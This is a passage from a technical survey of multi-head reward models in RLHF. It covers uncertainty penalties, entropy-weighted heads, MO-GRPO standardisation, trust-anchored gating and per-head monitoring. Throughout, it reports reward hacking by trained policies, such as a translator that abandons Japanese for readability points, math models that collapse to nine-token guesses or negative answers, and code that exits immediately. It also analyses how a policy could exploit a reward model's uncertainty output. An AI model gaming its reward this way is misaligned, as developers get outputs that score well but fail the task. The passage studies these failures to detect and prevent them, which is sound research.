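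They nevertheless recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, so the estimate of a penalty whose true value is 1.25 would have a standard error of almost 0.9. The exact formula also has a weakness at small $\beta$, where one unusually low score can determine the result. A developer who uses the approximation could at least stop the reward from falling below the lowest member's score.

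The ten-member illustration is the paper's only numerical check. Hahami and colleagues trained no reward model or policy, so their contribution is to state what each rule assumes. They stress that the variance has to track epistemic uncertainty. They also suspect that the freely tuned $\lambda$ in earlier work made up for badly calibrated variances. If so, fixing $\lambda$ at $1/(2\beta)$ would make calibration essential.

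### PURM's overlap penalty

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* does test its rule in policy training. The model, PURM, has one head for the mean of an answer's reward and one for the logarithm of its standard deviation. It predicts a vote by averaging the logistic function over the normal distribution of the reward difference:

$$P(A\succ B)=\mathbb E_{z}\big[\sigma(z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;s_A^2+s_B^2\big).$$

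Training approximates the average with random draws. Doubling every mean and standard deviation changes the predictions because the logistic function has a fixed width, whereas it would leave the Gaussian reward model's predictions unchanged.

PURM's measure of uncertainty is the overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other answers. For two normal distributions the overlap (called the Bhattacharyya coefficient) is

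$$\mathrm{BC}=\sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distant ones. During policy training, the program stores the means and standard deviations of up to a million recent answers. An answer's uncertainty $u$ is its average overlap with them, and its reward is $\mu-10u$.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on four preference datasets and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's. The policy won 14.6% of these comparisons before PPO.

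| Reward | Best win rate | Step at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Minimum of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean of five minus half their variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| BRME | 40.7% | 832 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM reached the highest win rate and kept improving the longest, with about a fifth of the compute of a five-model ensemble. Its preference accuracy hardly differed from the others' (84.2% on RewardBench, against 82.9% for the single model and 84.8% for the mean of five), so better ranking is unlikely to explain the result. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as the Bradley-Terry model, and raising the penalty's multiplier from 10 to 50 made training unstable.

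It is less clear whether this worked by measuring uncertainty, because the overlap also depends on the means. Suppose all the stored answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| New answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Overlap $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| Same mean, wider spread | 0 | 3 | 0.77 | −7.7 |
| Very high mean | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
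| Very low mean | −4 | 1 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

The wider distribution gets a smaller penalty than the typical one, and the answer with a very low mean gets a higher reward than a typical one. These effects are weaker for real answers, whose means vary, but the rule still favours answers whose scores stand out.

The tests of PURM's uncertainty have the same weakness. When the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a growing share of the training pairs, the average overlap rose until half the labels were wrong and then fell. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same spread for every answer should show this too, because contradictory labels pull its scores together. The overlap was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat, but the researchers measured it between answers from the same dataset, so a model that gives all Japanese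 answers nearly the same score would produce a high overlap without a larger standard deviation.

Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the overlap gave worse policies. Overlap may be the better measure of uncertainty, or the benefit may have come from stretching the scores. Giving every answer the same standard deviation while keeping the overlap penalty would distinguish between these explanations.

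### ENCORE's entropy weights

The rules so far change the reward of individual answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, instead set the weights of whole heads, in a model that rates answers on ten safety rules such as preventing discrimination. Each weight depends on the entropy of the head's ratings over the training set, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over many values:

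$$H_k=-\sum_z p_k(z)\ln p_k(z),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers rated $z$ under rule $k$. With the default $\tau=2$, a rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with an entropy of 2.5.

The idea came from a pattern in ratings by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored both answers in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. The higher a rule's entropy, the less often its ratings favored the answer people preferred. Over the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was $-0.84$ on HH-RLHF, $-0.96$ on a second safety dataset and $-0.93$ on the two combined. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), a preprint by the same team, reports a correlation of $-0.89$ with twenty rules and a smaller rating model.

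Li and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with ten heads and combined its ratings in several ways. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks.

| Weights | Prompts in Do Not Answer | Harmless prompts the model should answer | All safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 66.4% | 53.6% | 76.4% |
| Random | 81.6% | 65.3% | 84.2% |
| Equal | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
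| Trained gate | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

Most of ENCORE's 3-point lead over equal weights comes from one task, Do Not Answer, which contains requests that a model should refuse. On the other four tasks, the two methods differ by 2 points or less. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%, but random weights scored 80.6%, so equal weights were a weak baseline there. The researchers did not train any policies with these rewards.

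A rule with low entropy may not be useful. A head that gives every answer the same rating has an entropy of zero and gets the largest weight, although it cannot rank anything. The preprint mentions this case and describes it as unlikely with a capable rating model. The same problem can arise in less extreme cases. A rule that rates half the answers 0 and half 1 has an entropy of 0.69, and one that rates 99% of them 1 has an entropy of 0.06. The second gets 38% more weight, even if the first separates safe from unsafe answers perfectly.

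Li and colleagues also prove that a maximally entropic rule gets almost no weight when the Bradley-Terry loss sets the weights. Their proof assumes that such a rule rates good answers no higher than bad ones. That assumption, rather than the entropy, makes the rule useless, because ratings can be spread evenly from 0 to 1 and still put the better answer first every time. The method therefore relies on the observed correlation, and a developer who rates different properties should check that correlation again before using these weights.

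### Penalising disagreement between people

ENCORE's entropy is calculated from one model's ratings of many answers, so a high value does not mean that people disagree. Penalizing disagreement between people is more contentious because, while it can lower the reward for answers with unreliable scores, it also lowers the reward for answers that people understand but value differently.

The choice of formula for combining the outputs matters. Suppose 100 readers rate three eulogies. The first is plain, and all of them rate it 1. The second has an allusion that 10 readers love and the rest do not notice, so the 10 rate it 5 and the others rate it 1. The third has a joke that 90 readers enjoy slightly (1.8) and 10 find hurtful ($-2.2$).

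| Rule | Plain | Allusion | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Exact effective reward with $\beta=1$ | 1.00 | 1.10 | −0.05 |
| 5% quantile | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.20 |

Both spread penalties rank the plain eulogy above the allusion, although no reader likes the allusion less and ten like it far more. They also penalise delight and hurt alike. The exact formula gives the allusion a small bonus and the joke a large penalty, while the quantile penalises only the joke. Some of the blandness that critics expect therefore comes from treating praise as risk, and a developer can avoid it by penalising only the low end of the distribution.

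That leaves a real conflict over the joke. Replacing it with the plain text lowers the score by 0.8 points for each of 90 readers and raises it by 3.2 points for each of the other 10. The average falls by 0.4, but the worst-off readers gain, and estimating uncertainty cannot settle whether the trade is worthwhile. Spread penalties can also favour majorities. If admirers and critics differ by 4 points, the standard deviation is 2.0 when half the readers dislike an answer but only 1.2 when a tenth do, so an answer disliked by a small minority receives a smaller penalty.

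*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The method needs no retraining and picks one of several candidate answers with the same exponential formula, applied to multiple preference samples or to a proxy for disagreement. A developer can cap or penalise the gap between the mean and this cautious score. Zou and colleagues report less disagreement and fewer very bad outcomes, with competitive average quality. This shows that a disagreement penalty need not lower average quality much. But the method only selects among answers that the policy already produces, so the result does not show whether training on the penalty would make those answers more alike.

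*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies the same discount for disagreement within an ensemble and variability among annotators. When Singha added 10% to 30% Gaussian noise to the annotations, the method's safety violations stayed near zero, while those of the baselines rose steadily. Random noise resembles careless annotation rather than two groups with opposite tastes, so the experiment supports discounting for annotation errors but does not settle whether to discount for disagreements about values.

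*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposing view, treating diverse answers as the rational response to uncertainty about the reward. If a prompt does not reveal what the user wants, one safe answer may be worse than several different ones. According to the paper, ordinary training over a distribution of reward functions often collapses to average behaviour, so it scores sets of answers together instead. For example, suppose 60 of 100 readers rate a joking eulogy 3, the other 40 rate it $-1$, and all 100 rate a plain one 1. Showing every reader only the joking eulogy gives an average rating of 1.4. If each reader can choose between the two, the average is 2.2. A reward that scores each answer separately can't represent this gain, whatever penalty it includes.

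A policy can also report the disagreement instead of avoiding it. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) trains a model to label subjective text and rewards it when its stated confidence is close to the split among annotators. This suits questions with a few possible labels, but not open-ended writing such as a eulogy, where a confidence statement would be out of place.

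### Keeping ignorance and disagreement apart

The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to penalise together by accident. Suppose several heads each predict a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $s_k^2$ for an answer. The variance of the combined distribution is

$$\frac1K\sum_k s_k^2+\mathrm{Var}(\mu_k),$$

where the first term describes predicted disagreement and the second the heads' own uncertainty. If these are 1 and 0.04, the effective-reward formula with $\beta=1$ subtracts 0.52, and 0.50 of that comes from disagreement. A developer who intended to penalise ignorance would mostly be penalising differences in taste. *RewardUQ* avoids this mixture by defining its confidence bounds as epistemic uncertainty about the reward.

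Giving each term its own multiplier makes the choice explicit:

$$R=\bar\mu-a\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_k)-b\,\frac1K\sum_k s_k^2 .$$

Developers can tune $a$ against gold scores or new human labels, because a good value stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The choice of $b$ depends on how much weight the developer gives to dissatisfied readers, so gold scores from a single model cannot guide it. The separation between disagreement and model uncertainty depends on the quality of the heads, since a variance head trained on votes also responds to patterns that the backbone has not learned. Collecting more votes on heavily penalised answers and retraining can help to distinguish these unlearned patterns from real disagreement.

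Evidence that a disagreement penalty makes policies bland is still indirect. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which RLHF without such a penalty reduced the variety of a model's answers, while the supervised training before it did not. A bland policy is therefore weak evidence against the penalty unless a policy trained without it is more varied. The PURM researchers show two examples that suggest the opposite, in which the policy trained on the ordinary reward model refused harmless requests and the one trained with PURM answered them. However, two selected examples are not enough to settle the question, and PURM's penalty mixes several things besides disagreement.

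To test this directly, researchers would train policies with the same reward model and the same $a$, changing only $b$, and compare them at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Several people from each group would rate every answer, so the researchers could report each group's average as well as the overall one. They would also need to sample many answers per prompt and measure how much the answers vary.

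## How a policy exploits one head and neglects the others

Training on a combined reward reinforces high-scoring answers regardless of which heads produced the score. A policy can therefore raise its reward through one head while the other heads' scores stagnate or fall. This can happen when one head's scores vary more than the rest, when one head's score is easier to raise, or when an uncertainty head's output is too low for some bad answers.

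### The output with the largest spread

Suppose the reward is the sum of two independent outputs whose standard deviations, across answers to the same prompt, are 1 and 0.1. The variance of the sum is $1+0.01$, and the first output supplies 99% of it. GRPO then divides the sum by its standard deviation, which rescales both parts equally, so the imbalance remains.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely GRPO's updates follow each reward. Let $R$ be the total reward and $A$ the advantage, which is GRPO's standardised version of it. For large groups,

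$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i,A)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,R)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_R}=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_R}.$$

In the example, the correlations are 0.995 for the first output and 0.0995 for the second.

The covariance in the numerator also predicts whether a head's average will rise or fall. Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{tR}$ and rescales, where $t$ grows from zero. The average of output $i$ is then

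$$m_i(t)=\frac{\mathbb E[r_i e^{tR}]}{\mathbb E[e^{tR}]},\qquad m_i'(0)=\mathbb E[r_iR]-\mathbb E[r_i]\,\mathbb E[R]=\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,R).$$

Suppose the reward is the sum of a preference score with a standard deviation of 3 and a brevity rating with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two have a correlation of $-0.6$. Their covariance is $-0.9$, so the covariance of brevity with the total is $0.25-0.9=-0.65$. Answers will get longer, even though brevity has a positive weight in the reward. That weight would have to exceed 3.6 for answers to get shorter. A developer can calculate this from a few hundred sampled answers before training the policy.

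The remedy of Ichihara and colleagues, which they also call MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^K\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_i)}{\operatorname{sd}(r_i)}.$$

If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding a constant to it doesn't change the advantage. This suits reward-model heads, whose scales are often arbitrary.

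However, standardising discards how much the answers differ. Correctness ratings of 3.99, 4.00, 4.00 and 4.01 produce the same standardised values as ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4. When all the answers to a prompt are about equally correct, the correctness head contributes mostly noise, scaled to the same size as real differences. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation in the denominator would limit this.

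### A translation model that stopped translating

Ichihara and colleagues tested the method by training small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, scored translation accuracy, and the other, jReadability, scored how easy the text was to read. The readability scores varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, the Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which received a readability score of 0.99.

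The table gives results on test sentences for two of the three models. GPT-4o-mini judged each trained model's translations against those of its starting version.

| Model and training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina, before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
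| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

Sampling more answers per prompt made the imbalance worse under GRPO. When the number of answers for Sarashina rose from 2 to 6, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed.

Translation into Chinese produced the same failure. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this share to 68.7%, and MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. When the researchers added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the share fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO, with similar win rates of 71.5% and 74.0%. The fault was therefore in the readability reward, which gave high scores to text in the wrong language. The large spread of that reward determined how far the policy exploited the fault.

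Dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, measured once on older translation data, also prevented the problem. So the rewards need comparable scales, but a developer doesn't have to recalculate the standard deviations for every group. The fixed values can become unsuitable when the type of text changes.

The experiment closest to a multi-headed reward model combined a 7-billion-parameter preference model with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. On general instructions, GRPO raised a Qwen policy's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it started. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right result when two equally important rewards conflict, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained nothing from the training. The researchers acknowledge that equal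 weights are unsuitable when one objective matters more or one reward model is less reliable, and suggest weighting the rewards after standardising them. They relied on automatic judges throughout, with no human ratings.

### The output that is easiest to satisfy

Two rewards can have the same spread and still differ in how hard they are to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026; not the Li and colleagues behind ENCORE) study a policy that answers one prompt. The policy can earn one point for being correct and another for being brief. It can choose an easy action, a hard action or one that earns nothing.

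The easy action is always brief and is correct with probability $\eta$, the compatibility of the two rewards. The hard action earns both points with the same probability $\eta$. When it doesn't earn both, it earns only the correctness point with probability $\rho$, the primary success rate, and otherwise earns nothing. The table shows the case where $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Action | Both points | Correct only | Brief only | Neither | Average total |
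|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Hard | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% | 1.01 |

The easy action leads by 0.09, exactly the share of hard attempts that fail. For an aggregation rule $f$ that treats the two rewards alike, the general formula for this lead is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big],$$

which is positive unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ equals 1.

The theorem covers every symmetric rule, meaning one whose result stays the same when the two rewards are swapped. The rule must also give more for one success than for none, and no less for two than for one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, the average GRPO update then makes the probability of the easy action approach 1 from any starting policy. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that starts with a 45% chance of the hard action and a 5% chance of the easy one. The hard action becomes more common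 at first because the policy samples it more often. The easy action then overtakes it and reaches 99% after about 10,000 updates.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If the developer values correctness at $w_P$ and brevity at $w_A$, the hard action is better whenever $\rho\,w_P>w_A$. With $w_P=0.9$ and $w_A=0.1$, the hard action is worth 0.83 and the easy one 0.19, so the policy converges on a much worse action. If the developer values both equally, the easy action is better, and training has succeeded when the policy converges on it.

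The theorem describes the average update, ignoring sampling randomness, in a model with one prompt and two yes-or-no rewards. Convergence can be slow, and with $\rho=0.5$, $\eta=0.8$ and an unfavourable start, the easy action needs a million updates to reach 99%. The proof does not cover MO-GRPO, because its advantage does not depend only on the total reward. In simulations with $\rho=0.9$ and groups of eight, MO-GRPO also ended at the easy action when $\eta$ was 0.1, but it kept the hard action from the same starting point when $\eta$ was 0.2.

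### The same failure in language models

Li and colleagues then trained language models on difficult mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and a second that was much easier to earn. In one setting, the easier reward was for answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it was for a negative final answer. This was a deliberate loophole, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

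| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% easier reward | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
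| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Constrained | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Easier reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models learned to write only a guessed number in about nine tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model still scored 0.220, almost three times its starting score, but it missed most of the improvement that training on correctness alone would have brought.

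The average rewards help to separate two causes of the failures in the table. Under equal weights, the larger model's guessing policy is correct in 20.7% of single attempts and always brief, for an average total reward of 1.207. The policy in the last row is correct 43.8% of the time and brief 70.5% of the time, for a total of 1.143, so the equal-weight reward is higher for guessing.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy in the last row would earn

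$$0.9\times0.438+0.1\times0.705=0.465,$$

while the guessing policy that GRPO actually produced earned only

$$0.9\times0.200+0.1\times1.000=0.280.$$

The weighted reward ranks the two policies correctly, but training still ended at the worse one. Training on the minimum has the same problem. The minimum equals the share of answers that are both correct and brief, which is 20.5% for the policy trained on it and 33.2% for the policy in the last row.

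For the weighted sum, Li and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's standardisation. Suppose that none of eight attempts at a hard problem is correct and one is brief. The rewards are 0.1 once and 0 seven times, with a mean of 0.0125 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The brief attempt gets an advantage of

$$\frac{0.1-0.0125}{0.033}\approx2.65,$$

exactly what it would get if the weight were 1, or 0.001. Hard problems produce many such groups, so a small weight gives little protection on them.

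Skipping the division by the standard deviation would preserve the weight. In the two-action model, the hard action then wins whenever $w_A/w_P<\rho$. But the researchers tested this variant only with equal weights, where it failed too, so its performance with a small weight is unknown. A weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) did not prevent the collapse, and a strong one (coefficient 1) prevented nearly all learning.

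The same thing happened when the models learned to write programs. Weighting the two rewards equally reduced the smaller model's pass@4 from 0.176 to zero when the second reward was for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, which is too fast for any correct solution. Most of the model's programs exited immediately without solving anything.

### Giving the easier reward only for correct answers

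The last row of the table uses a rule that Li and colleagues call trust-anchored gating. For correctness $r_P$ and an easier reward $r_A$, each 0 or 1, the reward is

$$R=r_P\,\frac{1+\lambda r_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it is brief, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a brief correct answer earns 1. In the two-action model, the average GRPO update now leads to the hard action for every positive $\lambda$, as long as the hard action sometimes succeeds.

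With brevity as the second reward, this rule reached a pass@4 of 0.581 on the larger model, compared with 0.220 for equal weights. The model's answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than after training on correctness alone. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered little, with accuracy on the smaller model staying between 25% and 28% as $\lambda$ went from 0.25 to 4.

The policy still learned to give short answers where they earned no reward. About 37% of the larger model's answers were short and wrong, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. Rewarding short correct answers apparently made the model write less in general, including on problems it could not solve.

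To decide which reward comes first, Li and colleagues propose training a copy of the policy on each reward alone for 300 steps and choosing the reward that moves the policy least, measured by the KL divergence per token. They expect an easy shortcut to take the policy far from its usual behaviour. Correctness moved the policy least in all their tests. On the larger model, brevity moved it about four times as far as correctness did. They note that a small movement does not guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants, and a developer who already knows which head matters most can skip this step.

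The rule must be adapted for a multi-headed reward model, because the heads return continuous scores. One option is to convert the main score into a calibrated probability $p$ that the answer is good, and to scale the second rating $a$ from 0 to 1. With $\lambda=1$, the reward becomes $p(1+a)/2$. A careful answer with $p=0.9$ and $a=0.2$ gets 0.54, and a careless one with $p=0.5$ and $a=1$ gets 0.50. Adding $p$ and $a$ instead would give them 1.1 and 1.5, reversing the order.

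Conditional credit can keep a policy from neglecting the main head but not from exploiting its errors, which now matter even more. If the main head overrates padded answers, they get a high $p$ and also qualify for the second reward. The rewards in these experiments were answer checkers, unit tests and simple rules, and the main one was almost never wrong. Heads on a shared backbone are often wrong, and tend to be wrong about the same answers.

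### Constrained RLHF

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). Instead of fixing a weight for each reward, the developer sets a target, and training adjusts the weight according to whether the policy meets it. Li and colleagues adapted the idea to their two rewards by maximising correctness while requiring the average of the easier reward to be at least $\tau$:

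$$R=r_P+\nu_t\,r_A,\qquad \nu_{t+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\nu_t+\alpha(\tau-\bar r_A)\big\}.$$

The weight $\nu_t$ rises while the policy misses the target and falls once the policy exceeds it. With the paper's settings of $\tau=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a policy that is always brief lowers the weight by 0.025 per batch, so a weight of 0.5 reaches zero in 20 batches, after which the policy trains on correctness alone.

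In principle, this should stop an easy reward from dominating, because exceeding the target earns nothing extra in the long run. But in the experiments on mathematics with Qwen models, the constrained policies ended about as badly as those with equal weights. A likely reason is that the correction came too late. By the time the weight reached zero, the policy was writing almost nothing but nine-token guesses. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, so it can't reinforce written-out solutions once the policy stops producing them. On the larger model, the constrained policy gave negative answers 92% of the time at the end, compared with 100% for equal weights, so it may have begun to recover slowly.

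Results with Llama models were better in one setting, where brevity was the second reward. The constrained policies were correct more than 60% of the time, compared with 77% after training on correctness alone.

The adaptation also put the constraint on brevity, the less important reward, so the policy could meet the average target with wrong answers. A developer could instead set a minimum score for the main head and optimise the others subject to that. If the main head is learned, the minimum would guarantee only a high score, so the developer would still have to check that the score still measures what it did at the start of training. Smaller steps, or a weight that reacts faster, might also catch the change while the policy still samples good answers.

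### When a second reward helps

A policy can improve on a second reward without neglecting the first. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects the prompt asks for. With this reward alone, the models drew the right objects but simplified the composition and left out backgrounds. Adding a reward model for human preferences brought back richer scenes and preserved the objects.

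The second reward delayed the shortcuts and made them less severe, but they could still dominate after long training, so the researchers recommend stopping early. A KL penalty only slowed the process. Policies trained with and without the penalty had similar faults at the same level of reward.

The second reward in this case measured something that the first one missed, and satisfying it required a better image. A policy can satisfy a brevity reward with a nine-token guess, without doing any mathematics. Helpfulness and correctness ratings are probably more like the second image reward, and a length rating more like the brevity reward, which fits with the rising gold scores of policies trained on SMORM.

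Liang and colleagues also used several heads on a shared backbone, but in the critic, the additional network that PPO uses to predict the reward an unfinished answer or image will eventually get. Their critic had one output head per reward. Compared with a critic that predicted all the rewards with a single head, it raised the policy's GenEval score from 0.424 to 0.499 and also improved the other two rewards. A developer who trains a policy with PPO on several reward-model heads might therefore benefit from giving the critic a matching set. This would help the policy learn from the rewards, but it would not make those rewards harder to exploit.

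### The uncertainty output as a target

An uncertainty penalty gives the policy another output to exploit. Under the rule $R=\mu-ks$, an answer gets a higher reward if its predicted standard deviation $s$ is low, whether or not that low value is justified.

The Finnish legal letter shows how this could happen. Its predicted variance depends on the weight $c$, which training on English leaves at an arbitrary value. An otherwise identical English letter has a predicted standard deviation of 0.83. If $c=3$, the Finnish letter's is 1.75, so the penalty discourages Finnish, as intended. If $c=-3$, it is 0.22, and at $k=1$ the policy gains 0.61 points by writing in Finnish, even if the letter is no better.

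Selection makes such errors more common among the answers that the policy learns to write. Suppose many answers have the same true quality and deserve the same uncertainty. The mean head makes errors $e_\mu$ with standard deviation $a$, and the uncertainty head makes errors $e_s$ with standard deviation $b$. If the errors are normal and independent, each answer's reward is too high by

$$E=e_\mu-k\,e_s.$$

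Among answers with a given excess $E$, the part that comes from underestimated uncertainty is on average

$$\mathbb E[-k\,e_s\mid E]=\frac{k^2b^2}{a^2+k^2b^2}\,E.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.3$, the uncertainty head accounts for 26% of the undeserved reward when the multiplier $k$ is 1 and 76% when $k$ is 3. Raising $k$ to make training more cautious therefore also makes this head the main source of undeserved reward.

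An ensemble of preference heads has a similar weakness. If all the heads overrate padded answers by about the same amount, padding raises the mean without raising the spread, so the penalty on spread does not discourage it. A policy can also exploit PURM's overlap penalty, because it favours answers whose scores stand out.

Uncertainty penalties can still help on balance, as they did for Lou and colleagues' policies. But you can't tell from a higher win rate whether a policy has also learned to write answers whose uncertainty the reward model underestimates.

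A developer can limit the gain from appearing certain by penalising only uncertainty above a normal level $s_0$:

$$R=\mu-k\max(0,\;s-s_0).$$

With $s_0=0.8$ and $k=1$, the English letter loses 0.03 points and the Finnish one loses nothing, so switching to Finnish gains 0.03 points instead of 0.61. Lou and colleagues' threshold has the same advantage.

The argument for this kind of exploitation is arithmetic, but an experiment could test how much it matters in practice. Researchers would train one policy on $\mu$ and another on $\mu-ks$, using the same reward model, and compare them at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. At each checkpoint, they would check the predicted uncertainty against the reward model's actual errors, measured with new human labels or a gold score. If the second policy's answers had lower predicted uncertainty than the first's but errors just as large, the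 second policy would have learned to exploit the uncertainty output. Repeating the experiment with larger $k$ would test whether the problem grows as the formula implies.

### Monitoring each head

The total reward can rise steadily during any of these failures, so developers need to record each head's average separately on the same fixed set of prompts. In the training curves of Li and colleagues, the easier reward rose first and then correctness fell, but a plot of the total alone would have shown only improvement.

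Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss a neglected head. When the smaller Qwen model learned to guess in nine tokens, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 6.8% to 11.9%, while the share of brief answers rose from 2.4% to 100%. Because both rewards improved, the loss is visible only in comparison with a policy trained on correctness alone, which reached 31.0% accuracy. A short control run trained only on the most important head is therefore worthwhile.

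Even comparing accuracy with a control run can fail to reveal the problem if the task is very hard. A Llama model whose answers had collapsed to about eight tokens still had 86% of its control's accuracy, because the control solved only 20% of the problems. Answer length would have revealed the collapse immediately, so the record should also include simple measurements such as length, language, refusals and repeated phrases.

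The checks also have to continue until the end of training. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with equal weights and the reward for negative answers, matched its control for most of the run. Its accuracy then collapsed and ended at 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the control.

In these experiments, the recorded main reward was trustworthy because it came from an answer checker. When the main reward comes from a reward-model head, a developer can detect hacking of that head only with information from outside the reward model, such as new human labels on the policy's current answers. For example, people could compare 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier checkpoint. The current policy's win rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to notice a fall from 50% to 40%. Ratings of separate properties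 would also help identify which head is wrong.

An independent reward model is cheaper than human labelling and can score every checkpoint. It should not contribute to the training reward, and its backbone and training data should both differ from those of the reward model used in training, since a model that shares either may make the same errors. If the developer repeatedly uses it to choose checkpoints, the chosen policies will begin to benefit from its errors too, and occasional human labels become more important.

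| What the record contains | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The total rises while one head's average falls | The policy is neglecting that head | Calculate each head's covariance with the total and adjust the scales or weights |
| One head quickly reaches its maximum and answers become uniform | The policy has found an easy way to satisfy that head | Give credit for that head only when the main head is satisfied |
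| A head's average rises but new human labels do not improve | The policy is exploiting errors in that head | Collect labels on current answers and retrain the reward model |
| Predicted uncertainty falls but errors on new labels do not | The policy is exploiting the uncertainty output | Penalise only uncertainty above a normal level, and recalibrate it |

When one of these patterns appears, the developer should correct the reward and return to a checkpoint from before the change. Most of the constrained policies did not recover the ability to solve the problems, even though they trained on correctness alone for much of their runs.
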